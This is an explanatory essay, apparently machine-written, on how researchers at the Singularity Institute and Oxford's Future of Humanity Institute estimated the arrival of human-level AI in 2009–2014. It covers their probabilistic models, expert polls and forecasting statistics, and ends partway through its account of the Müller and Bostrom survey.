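# When the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute expected human-level AI: estimates of 2009 to 2014 and what happened since

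## The two institutes and what their estimates measured

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual work. Between 2009 and 2014, two small research groups, the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, tried to estimate when it would arrive. Their researchers built models, polled experts, collected old predictions and gave their own odds. Most of the middle estimates they published fell between 2040 and 2050. Two leading people at the Singularity Institute differed much more widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2035, and Carl Shulman by about 2080.

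### The people and what they did

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The reasoning behind the institute, given in its *Strategic Plan* (2011), was that once machines were better than people at designing AI, they could improve their own designs, perhaps quickly enough to leave human intelligence far behind (an "intelligence explosion"). What happened next would depend on the goals their makers had given them. Yudkowsky researched "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are beneficial and stay that way.

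The institute was tiny for an organisation with that agenda. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed its staff in February 2011, and Karnofsky (2011) reports total expenses of around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky was then writing two books on rationality, while Shulman and Anna Salamon were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern that April and was executive director by November, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute also agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two, and MIRI (2013) announced the new one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the following month.

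FHI was more academic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that for the first few years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Much of the early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a scanned brain on a computer. AI became central only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Armstrong joined FHI in 2011 to work on AI safety. The institute closed in April 2024.

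The two groups were connected mainly through people who wrote together. Shulman and Armstrong co-wrote an abstract on the intelligence explosion while Armstrong was still at the company InhibOx. Armstrong later worked with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute on *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, whose title page lists both institutes. The Singularity Institute commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect the old predictions it analysed, and Sotala and Armstrong then sorted and analysed them, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI predictions dataset* (2015) records.

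They also went to each other's events. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. *Singularity Summit 2009* (Khan, 2009) reviews each talk at that year's Summit, including Salamon's on the intelligence explosion and another speaker's on a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation. Their online audiences overlapped too. FHI had helped to start the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky used his posts there to seed the forum LessWrong in 2009. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) describes how fifteen people, recruited from LessWrong by the Singularity Institute, spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara working on its projects. One of them, a software developer from Sweden, wrote in the comments that the work had included The Uncertain Future, a website that turned a visitor's probabilities into a forecast, and papers with Shulman.

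Because of this overlap, agreement between an estimate from Oxford and one from California is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the people behind the two estimates had read the same arguments, and some had written them together.

### Why a date mattered

The 2011 strategic plan listed estimating "prospects for AGI development" among its research tasks (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks). The institute had a practical reason to want such estimates, because it had half a million dollars a year to spend, and whatever it spent on mathematicians then could not go to recruiting or training people who might do better mathematics fifteen years later.

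Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, examined that trade-off in a 2014 essay. Ord called research done decades ahead of a danger nearsighted, because it may address the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or a problem that other people would have solved anyway with better tools. Building a movement is more valuable early, since people who join early recruit others. An hour of it at the start "could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour" later. Ord then used the medians from FHI's latest expert poll, 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most eminent group, which left about 25 to 35 years. Over that period, Ord thought it plausible that specific technical research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on choosing a direction was worth ten times as much early as late.

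The case for waiting depends heavily on the dates, and most of it disappears if human-level AI is ten years away. Ord saw exceptions even on the long timetable, because some research has to be done in sequence and can't be sped up by adding people, and a field with no technical results would struggle to attract serious academics. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt added another argument, which any planner would find the hardest to set aside.

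If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra hour of technical work will matter more. That is a reason to do some of this work now as a hedge, whatever the median estimate is.

When Yudkowsky learned in 2013 that Shulman's median estimate was late in the century, he replied that if he believed it, he would spend almost all of his current time and funding on trying to launch the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that taught reasoning skills. He added that he might still work on Friendly AI, because that was his comparative advantage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also considers how expected arrival dates should affect strategy. It recommends weighing the probability of each date against how much good a given strategy could do if that date were right.

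### What a date in these estimates means

Weighing dates in this way takes more than one year per forecaster. It takes a probability distribution, which spreads a forecaster's belief over all the years in which the thing might happen. Researchers usually report three points on it. Take an invented forecaster who gives a 10% chance that human-level AI will exist by the end of 2025, a 50% chance by the end of 2045 and a 90% chance by the end of 2110. If $F(t)$ is the probability that it exists by the end of year $t$, then

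$$F(2025) = 0.1, \quad F(2045) = 0.5, \quad F(2110) = 0.9.$$

The 50% date, 2045, is this forecaster's median, not a prediction that human-level AI will arrive that year. If the probability is spread evenly between the dates, the 40 percentage points in the 20 years before 2045 come to 2 a year, and the 40 points in the 65 years after it come to about 0.6 a year. So 2045 itself has a chance of roughly 2%, and the decade from 2041 to 2050 about 13%. The 10% beyond 2110 includes the possibility that nobody ever builds human-level AI.

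Now suppose 2025 ends without human-level AI. The forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance, so it doesn't discredit the forecast. But the forecaster must now rule out the years that have passed and rescale the remaining probabilities, which moves the median from 2045 to about 2053. Because waiting alone makes a forecast later, forecasters who move their medians earlier as the years pass must have learned something about AI that outweighs this effect.

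The median may also differ from the most likely year. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year in that forecast is 2028 and the median is 2030, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by the 2028 peak. Ord complains that most people hear any named year as a deadline and may start grumbling that nothing has happened once it passes.

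A group's median is the middle of its members' answers. If five people have 50% dates of 2030, 2035, 2045, 2080 and 2150, the group median is 2045. It stays at 2045 if the last person switches from 2150 to "never". Pollsters like medians for this reason, since an average can't include "never". But a median doesn't show how far apart the answers are. In FHI's January 2011 poll the median 50% date was 2050, but Timelines gives a range of roughly 2040 to 2080 for the answers. If the group were only Yudkowsky and Shulman, the median would be the midpoint between their dates, around 2057, which neither of them held as an estimate.

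Pollsters normally take the median answer separately for the 10%, 50% and 90% questions. Those three medians can come from three different people, so the curve through them may not match anyone's beliefs. Averaging everyone's probabilities for each year instead shows their disagreement as a wider spread. Ord suggests that mixing a few experts' distributions in this way is a reasonable approach for a planner.

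### The small print

Most of these estimates were conditional on no catastrophe halting progress. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that science would continue without major disruption. This was a substantial assumption for people who studied nuclear war and engineered pandemics professionally.

Suppose the invented forecaster's dates are all conditional on no catastrophe halting AI research, and the same person sees a 10% chance that a disaster stops the research for good before human-level AI arrives. The overall chance of human-level AI by 2045 is then 45% rather than 50%. It reaches 50% only when $F(t)$ reaches $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, which happens around 2054. The 10% chance of disaster therefore moves the date back by nine years without any change of opinion about AI. The condition covers only disasters, so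 the forecast still has to account for funding cuts, slower chips and the difficulty of the problem. Since no catastrophe has halted AI research up to December 2026, readers can compare the conditional dates with events directly.

The definition of human-level AI can shift a date by much more. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as "broadly human-equivalent in its capabilities", and the two FHI polls each used a different wording. Muehlhauser, who later studied the subject for the funder Open Philanthropy, preferred to forecast what machines can do rather than how they do it, partly because economic incentives are tied more to capabilities than to any particular technical solution. A definition based on capabilities still allows very different dates. A machine that does any desk job may come long before one that can also fit a boiler, since the second needs a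 capable robot body. It may also be possible to build a system years before running it costs less than a salary. If the definition demands *every* job, the date depends on the last few, and Ord points out that people may reserve some of those for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with what AI can do.

In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord set the bar higher, though he allowed that the matter was debatable, and gave a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. Both thresholds are casually called "human-level AI", so people who agree about the speed of progress could still give dates twelve or more years apart. Similarly, Bostrom gave 2004 to 2024 in a 1997 paper as the period in which enough *computing power* for human-level AI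 would become available, not when the AI itself would arrive.

### AI as it stood

In 2009, AI consisted mostly of separate programs, each built for one kind of task, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or filtering spam. Few researchers worked on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data. Sandberg writes that most mainstream thinkers did not regard the field as moving fast, and that FHI was somewhat unusual in thinking that AI might transform the world in the not-too-distant future. Early signs of change came in January 2011, when Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke at FHI's first AI conference, and in autumn 2012, when a deep neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By then The Uncertain Future had been online for about three years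 and FHI's first poll was well over a year old. According to Sandberg, the developments in machine learning that followed surprised even people inside the field.

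## Models that built a date from its parts, 2009 to 2014

On 12 December 2009, the Singularity Institute announced the release of a website called The Uncertain Future. Visitors entered their own probabilities for the things human-level AI seemed to depend on, such as cheaper computing and a better understanding of the brain. The software combined the answers into a curve showing the chance of human-level AI by each year up to 2070. Because the curve depended on each visitor's answers, the institute published no date of its own with the site. Seven people did most of the development in the summer of 2008, according to the notes that accompany the code.

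Five of the seven had explained the reasoning at a conference in Spain that July. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) objected to the two usual ways of forecasting AI. One was to extend a trend, but trends easily break when the circumstances behind them change. The other was to describe in detail how the future would go, but so many things affect AI that any single story is improbable, and psychologists had found that even experts become too confident in a scenario they can easily picture. The paper's example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave timelines for AI without probabilities.

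The proposed method asks about each factor separately and takes each answer as a probability distribution. Two people who disagree about AI can then see which factor they disagree about. A user who knows nothing about nuclear war can borrow an expert's figures for that question and think harder about the others. The method can also reveal mistakes. If a visitor's gut feeling about the date differs wildly from the computed curve, the visitor must have made a mistake somewhere. The mistake may be in the separate answers, as The Uncertain Future's FAQ concedes, because a gut feeling can draw on information that none of them contains.

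The developers defended asking visitors to make up numbers by arguing that everyone already acts on rough odds. Someone crossing a road checks for cars but not for falling anvils, and doesn't need statistics on anvils to do so. They warned that people tend to be overconfident, and that a visitor who started from the site's default curves would probably adjust them too little. The expert opinions listed beside the questions presumably influenced visitors in the same way. Many had a button that loaded the developers' interpretation of the expert's view, so it matters how the developers turned words into curves.

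### The questions

*Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the front page of The Uncertain Future, divided the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible, how long it would take under business as usual, how a catastrophe would change that date, and how smarter scientists would change it.

On the first part, a visitor could load a 90% probability for the physicist Stephen Hawking, who saw no reason why circuits couldn't do what the brain's molecules do, or 5% for the philosopher John Searle, who had argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough by itself for thinking. But the site's definition of human-level AI required only the ability to solve problems and achieve goals, not consciousness, so a machine could meet it even if Searle was right.

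Most of the business-as-usual questions were about "neuromorphic" AI, the site's term for software that copies the brain in enough detail to reproduce its intelligence. Three questions dealt with its builders' need for a big enough computer.

The first of these was when Moore's law would level off. As used here, the law says that the computing power a given sum buys tends to double about every 18 months. Pat Gelsinger of Intel expected the doubling to continue through 2029. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, for whom the law is named, said in 2005 that chips would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years. Kurzweil thought new kinds of hardware would keep replacing old ones, which the developers took to mean at least another century of falling costs.

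The next part was the amount of computation a brain needs. Kurzweil's estimate was $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ operations a second, about what the ten fastest supercomputers of 2008 could do. Bostrom's was about $2 \times 10^{19}$, scaled up from Blue Brain, a project by Swiss researchers and IBM to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons. The centres of the two loaded curves differed by a factor of about 60,000, or 24 years of Moore's law. The developers also made the Bostrom curve extremely broad, with a standard deviation of three factors of ten, so a requirement a thousand times higher or lower would not have been very surprising.

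The third hardware question was how much money the best-funded project would have to spend.

Visitors then estimated when neuroscientists would understand the brain well enough to copy it. Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, hoped to model a complete human brain within ten years, and the curve for his view had a median of 2018. The median for Kurzweil's was 2029. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below the neuron, and for his view the developers wrote that we would "never" get the software right. The curves they used can't represent "never", so they set the median at about 2266. Because the model stopped in 2070, this had much the same effect.

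The only question about AI *not* modelled on the brain was what year it would arrive. The table shows five of the presets a visitor could load, with the medians and the chances by 2070 calculated from each preset's underlying numbers.

| Expert | View behind the setting | Median | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | Fully intelligent robots before 2050 | 2040 | 99% |
| Jeff Hawkins, author of *On Intelligence* | AI built on the brain's general principles will come before a detailed copy | 2050 | 79% |
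| Nick Bostrom | Less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033 | 2050 | 65% |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | A very long way still to go | 2098 | 18% |
| John McCarthy, AI pioneer | Perhaps five years, perhaps 500, though probably not that long | about 2150 | 13% |

The developers supplied most of the precision in these settings. Hawkins's view was about which kind of AI would come first, not when. A second setting for Moravec had a median of 2020, but it was based only on the claim that the supercomputers of 2008 were already fast enough to simulate a brain if anyone had known how.

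For catastrophes, visitors entered the yearly risk of a nuclear war severe enough to set AI back by decades or centuries, and could let it rise or fall between 2010 and 2070. They could load an estimate of 1% a year from Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who had studied the risk for decades. Over sixty years, that gives about a 45% chance of war. But Hellman's figure was for *any* nuclear war between major powers, and some of those wars would not set AI back by decades. The model also covered disasters other than nuclear war.

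The last group of questions concerned raising the intelligence of scientists. One method was repeated embryo selection, which Shulman (2009) explained in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?*, a page written for the site. Laboratories would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, fertilise the eggs, read the embryos' genes and pick the best. They would then turn cells from those embryos into new eggs and sperm and repeat the process, without waiting 16 to 18 years for each generation to grow up. The resulting children would still have to grow up, so even if the technique had been ready in 2020, they could hardly have been doing AI research before the 2040s. One user thought that designer babies might turn out shallow and slow research down, but could not enter that answer on the graph.

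### From answers to a curve

The developers combined all this in a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and the probabilities for each item depend only on the items with arrows pointing to it. "Continuous-time" means an item can change at any moment, for example from "not enough neuroscience" to "enough". The visitor supplied the numbers for a diagram whose arrows the developers had fixed.

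One of the site's technical pages, *A5 Math*, gives the calculation for brain-based AI. The chance that it exists by year $t$ is

$$P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{enough hardware by } t) \times P(\text{enough neuroscience by } t).$$

The hardware is sufficient once

$$\text{computing power per dollar} \times \text{dollars available} \ge \text{computing power the brain needs}.$$

The first of these three quantities rises exponentially from year to year, then gradually flattens towards a ceiling whose height is also uncertain. The budget and the brain's requirement are unknown but stay fixed for the whole run.

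Most of the inputs had log-normal distributions, in which the *logarithm* of a quantity follows the familiar bell curve. The developers chose this shape because such uncertainties run over factors of ten and because log-normal curves arise when many independent factors multiply together. For dates, they counted the years from 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. The chance that something has happened by year $t$ is then

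$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10}(t - 1950) - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm and $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

The Bostrom setting for AI not modelled on the brain had $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, so its median is $10^2 = 100$ years after 1950, or 2050. The year 2033 is 83 years after 1950, and the logarithm of 83 is about 1.92, or 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. The setting therefore gives a 34% chance of human-level AI by 2033, which fits Bostrom's statement well. About two-thirds of the probability lies between 2013 and 2108, a range that extends 37 years before the median and 58 years after it. Taken literally, the curve also gives about a one-in-eight chance that human-level AI arrived before the website launched, because it is so broad and starts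 in 1950.

The next step, in The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math*, was to add the second route. If $B$ is the chance of brain-based AI by some year and $N$ the chance of any other kind, the chance of at least one of them is

$$B + N - BN.$$

The last term removes the cases that would otherwise count twice. One user published results that gave a 70% chance of brain-based AI by 2070 and a 90% chance of some kind of AI, which implies about 67% for the other route.

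The software then allowed for disasters and for faster research by enhanced scientists. *A10 Math* describes its last output as the chance that either AI or a disaster had ended business as usual by a given year. Anyone who took that curve for a forecast of AI alone would have been badly misled, because the same user's answers implied a 48% chance of a major disaster by 2070.

### Four scenarios from two unknowns

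An example with invented numbers shows where the spread of dates comes from. Suppose that in 2010 the best-funded project can afford $10^{15}$ operations a second. The brain needs either $10^{18}$ (60% likely) or $10^{20}$ (40%). Computing power per dollar grows tenfold every five years, about the pace of Moore's law, until either 2020 (60%) or 2040 (40%), and then tenfold every twenty years.

| Brain needs | Fast growth ends | Enough hardware in | Probability |
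|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 2040 | 2025 | 24% |
| $10^{20}$ | 2040 | 2035 | 16% |
| $10^{18}$ | 2020 | 2040 | 36% |
| $10^{20}$ | 2020 | 2080 | 24% |

In the third row, for instance, the project reaches $10^{17}$ by 2020 and needs another twenty years for the last factor of ten. The median date is 2040. The dates range from 2025 to 2080, even though each unknown has only two possible values.

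The most likely scenario has a probability of 36%. Rayhawk and colleagues reported the same pattern among real users, many of whom found that they had given their "mainline" scenario a probability of less than 50%. These dates are for the hardware alone. If there is an independent 50% chance of enough neuroscience by 2040, the 76% chance of having the hardware by then becomes a 38% chance of having both.

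That last multiplication is only valid if the hardware and the neuroscience are independent. The developers assumed this throughout, although they knew it was false, and their FAQ lists it first among the model's simplifications. For example, if a rough copy of the brain is enough, builders need both less computing power and less neuroscience.

Because the model treated its inputs as independent, it gave too little weight to both very early dates and long stagnation. If there is a 20% chance of enough hardware by some early year and a 20% chance of enough neuroscience, the chance of both is 4% if the two are independent, but 20% if both depend entirely on whether a rough copy of the brain works. The effect is reversed for the two routes to AI. If each has a 50% chance by 2070, the chance that both fail is 25% if they are independent, but could be as high as 50% if both depend on the general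 pace of technology. A visitor who followed the advice to widen every curve would have corrected some of this, but the model would still have treated the inputs as independent.

A smaller simplification was that enhanced scientists' only effect was to speed up AI research. In the model, they didn't raise the risk of disaster or get better at enhancing people.

### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

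Sandberg built a narrower model that covered only whole brain emulation. It followed from the 2008 roadmap, which drew on a workshop. To emulate a brain, researchers would have to scan it, understand it well enough to turn the scan into a working model, and own a computer that could run the model. The date depends on which of these three capabilities arrives last. If each independently has an even chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three are ready is 12.5%.

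Sandberg used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and works out the resulting date. The model's probability of emulation by 2060 is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then. In the invented example above, about 360 of a thousand runs would give the date 2040 and about 240 would give 2080. The Uncertain Future's developers calculated their distributions directly, without random draws, but both methods produce a probability of arrival by a given date.

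In 2013 Shulman described an early version of Sandberg's model as a wide curve centred near 2075, and Sandberg published the model the following year. The roadmap helps to explain why the curve was wide. Nobody knew how much detail an emulation would need, and more detail takes more computation. For the three levels of detail that the workshop's participants found most plausible, the roadmap estimated $10^{18}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOPS (arithmetic operations a second), according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. At one doubling every 18 months, computers take about 20 years to get from the lowest figure to the middle one and another 15 to reach the highest. This 35-year spread doesn't include uncertainty about scanning, neuroscience or the future of Moore's law. Estimates by other authors widened the range to between $10^{12}$ and $10^{28}$ FLOPS.

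A median near 2075 for emulation isn't a median for human-level AI. An emulation would count as human-level AI, but so would a machine built in some other way, and a second route can only bring the date forward. Suppose emulation has a 50% chance by 2075 and other approaches have an independent 40% chance. By the formula above, the chance of some human-level AI by then is 70%. Sandberg's curve therefore works as a late limit, and anyone who wanted to place human-level AI itself around 2075 on the strength of it would have to think the other routes had almost no chance of getting there first. (Whether emulation deserved so much attention in the first place is a separate question.)

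### What the models left out

The Uncertain Future included a question about money, but the budget was a single unknown sum that stayed the same from 2010 to 2070. A visitor could enter a very large budget, but not a growing one. If the project's budget in the invented example also rises tenfold every five years, all four scenarios give dates between about 2017 and 2024, instead of between 2025 and 2080. The possible end of Moore's law in 2020 then makes little difference, because the growing budget compensates for it. Spending on AI did rise steeply over the following years.

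The budget also affected only the brain-based route. For every other kind of AI, the visitor chose a date directly, without entering anything about hardware, money or research. Somebody who expected big computers to make AI easier had to work out the effect themselves and move the whole curve. That defeated the purpose of asking separate questions, since two visitors whose dates for AI of these other kinds were fifty years apart could not tell why they disagreed.

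There was also no input for learning methods that improve with more computation and data. The site described AI that wasn't brain-based as the product of a theory of intelligence, or of reverse-engineering the brain in broad outline. It described brain-based AI as the only kind that programmers might build without understanding in detail how it worked, because they would be copying something that already worked. A large network that learns from data doesn't fit either description well, because its builders don't copy a particular brain or need a worked-out theory of intelligence. Including this possibility would have turned Sandberg's model into a different one, since better learning methods don't affect how soon someone can scan and copy a brain.

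## Polls of experts, 2009 to 2013

A poll avoids the problem of missing inputs because nobody has to list any. Respondents give a date that already reflects whatever they believe about chips, budgets or learning methods. But the pollster can't tell afterwards which belief was wrong. The results also depend heavily on who answers.

In four polls between 2009 and 2013, the median date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance fell between 2035 and 2050. The polls collected about 250 sets of dates, including some from people who took part more than once. Roughly seven in ten sets came from people at a conference on AGI, machine intelligence or the theory of AI, who were already interested enough in the subject to attend.

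### Asking the people who wanted to build it

The AGI conferences are for researchers who want to build human-level AI directly, which was a minority interest within the field. Seth Baum, Ted Goertzel and Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09 in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists eleven of them as academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. The questionnaire was on paper and was not anonymous. The response rate is unknown.

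The questions covered four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of about nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. In a Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The median date for a 50% chance was 2030 for third-grade ability and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

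Nader Elhefnawy noted in the blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) that fifteen of the 21 experts expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, but that some answered "never", particularly for superhuman AI. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported in *How long until human-level AI?* that all 21 nevertheless gave at least some chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within a few decades.

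The order of the milestones surprised the pollsters. Nearly everyone would put a nine-year-old's schoolwork before a Nobel prize, but the Turing test is harder to place. One respondent thought it harder than Nobel-quality science, because a machine would need the same intelligence and would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

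Later summaries usually take the Turing test date, 2040, as the group's date for human-level AI. When some participants asked which version of the test to consider, the pollsters told them to assume an hour's conversation rather than five minutes, because a chatbot might pass the short version with tricks. AI Impacts suspects that the pollsters still meant ordinary social conversation, not a probing test of everything a person can do in writing. If so, the Nobel question may be the better proxy for human-level AI. Using it moves the median by only five years, but moves the 90% date from 2075 to 2100.

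People attending an AGI conference were also likely to be hopeful about AGI. Three years earlier, the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, had asked a similar question of a much broader audience, including founders of the field, graduate students and a few theoreticians. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never", so fewer than one in five thought it could happen by 2056.

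Some of the gap between the two conferences must come from the wording, since simulating *every* aspect of human intelligence is a stricter test than holding a conversation. It is hard to believe that the wording explains all of it. (The 2009 respondents also thought that a large increase in funding would change their dates very little.)

### Oxford, January 2011, and a question about a quiz show

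FHI ran its first poll at a conference held over a long weekend. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes the event as a mixture of philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom spoke there. The post *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference* records that Moshe Looks of Google also spoke, on how enormous data sets might lead to a statistical kind of "intelligence" quite unlike the traditional view of AI.

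On 16 January the participants received a two-page form. Thirty-five people returned it, about 41% of those present. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that take scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents were to assume that no global catastrophe halted progress.

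The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Half of the 50% dates fell between 2040 and 2080, and the full range was 2030 to 3050. Two people's answers implied that HLMI was impossible. Three others put the probability that it would ever be developed between 50% and 90%, so they had a 50% date but no 90% date.

This group was more cautious than the one in Washington, though Müller and Bostrom remark that many of the same people took part in both. Its 50% date was ten years later than the 2009 date for the Turing test, and its 90% date was 75 years later. The Oxford definition was more demanding, which may account for much of the difference. The audience was also more mixed, with eight respondents from AI and robotics, eight from computer science and engineering, six from philosophy, and the rest from fields as far apart as neuroscience and literature.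 Most had given the subject much thought, and on average they rated their involvement just below "minor research focus".

Respondents also estimated the probability that IBM's computer Watson would beat the two most successful human champions at *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz full of puns and general knowledge. The match was due to be played soon after the survey, on 14 to 16 February. The median estimate was 64.5%, and answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Watson won the match. Another question was what milestone would mean that HLMI was five years away.

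One way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The median answer scores $(1 - 0.645)^2 \approx 0.13$, which is better than 50%, though not by a huge margin. The most confident respondent scores 0.01 and the least confident 0.49.

This result is only weak evidence about predictions for 2050. It comes from a single question about an event four weeks away, and IBM had already been playing practice matches. (One respondent had heard about a practice match and thought that Watson had already won the real contest.) Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 64.5% should be on the wrong side about one time in three. The answers do show that the respondents had little inside knowledge. They had a serious interest in machine intelligence, but only a mild opinion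 about the most publicised AI contest of the year a month before it took place. The philosophers' median was 50% and that of the general academics and business people was 70%, but with so few people in each group the difference could easily be chance.

Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised "a large grain of salt". They noted that some people had come in groups, whose members' views were probably correlated. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, a post on his own blog, Sandberg (as Anders3, 2011) compared the result with the AGI-09 survey and a 2007 online poll. He observed that the people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". That seems right, so agreement between the polls is weak evidence, and so is agreement between the two institutes.

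### Kruel's emails, and Shane Legg

From 2011 Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong, sought views from outside that circle by emailing academics to ask what they thought about AI and its possible risks. Kruel explained that the questions were for a community blog and did not come from a journalist. The index page, *Interview series on risks from AI*, lists some eminent people with no particular connection to AGI, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman, as well as several people who were trying to build AGI.

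AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and gives medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Its 50% date, 2035, is the earliest of the four exercises. But only twenty of the 37 gave a full set of dates. The median of 37 dates is the nineteenth in order, so it would be the second-latest of those twenty people's dates if the other seventeen all expected later dates, and the second-earliest if they all expected earlier ones. Neither extreme is likely, but someone who thinks "human-level AI" is too vague to date probably doesn't expect it by 2030, so the missing answers were perhaps later on the whole.

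The wording may also have made the dates earlier. Kruel first asked about human-level machine intelligence. The later version asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, though it could be better at some of these than at others. AI Impacts says this might come before fully human-level AI, since it leaves out social skills and everything physical. Kruel's later question also assumed "beneficial political and economic development", so the estimates were for fairly favourable conditions.

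Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before and had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. His 50% date was two years earlier than anyone's in the Oxford poll, and his 90% date matched the earliest one there. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal curve, the lopsided shape that The Uncertain Future also used, with a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028.

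Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first predicted this date more than twenty years earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Most AI researchers had dismissed the prediction for much of that time. He has kept the year but become more specific about the target. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now means an agent able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. The 2011 question didn't separate the two, so his forecast may have slipped a little even though the date is the same.

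Others in the same series gave much later dates. Michael Littman, whose research group used robots to demonstrate learning algorithms, answered 2050, 2062 and 2112. He thus saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2050, the year by which Legg thought it 90% likely. Nils Nilsson, who had written textbooks on AI and a history of the field, answered 2030, 2050 and 2100.

### The largest of the polls

By 2012 the existing polls were small, and most had drawn on the same few gatherings. Müller and Bostrom set out to ask a wider range of people, and to use questions close enough to the old ones for comparison. They invited four groups:

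- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki (PT-AI), many of whom were sceptical about claims of easy progress;
- participants in two conferences on AGI and its impacts in Oxford in December 2012;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers;
- the 100 living AI researchers with the most citations, according to a Microsoft database.

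Each invited person received an email, then up to two reminders. In the letter to the most-cited researchers, Müller and Bostrom asked them to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Of the 549 invited, 170 (31%) replied. Some respondents are counted twice, because anyone who belonged to two of the groups filled in the form once and Müller and Bostrom added the answers to both groups.

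About 65% of the AGI participants answered, compared with 29% of the most-cited researchers and 10% of the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organised the Thessaloniki conference and hosted the Oxford ones, so the people in those groups knew who was asking. The poll invited a broader range of people than its predecessors, but participants in these conferences supplied 115 of the 170 replies, about two-thirds.

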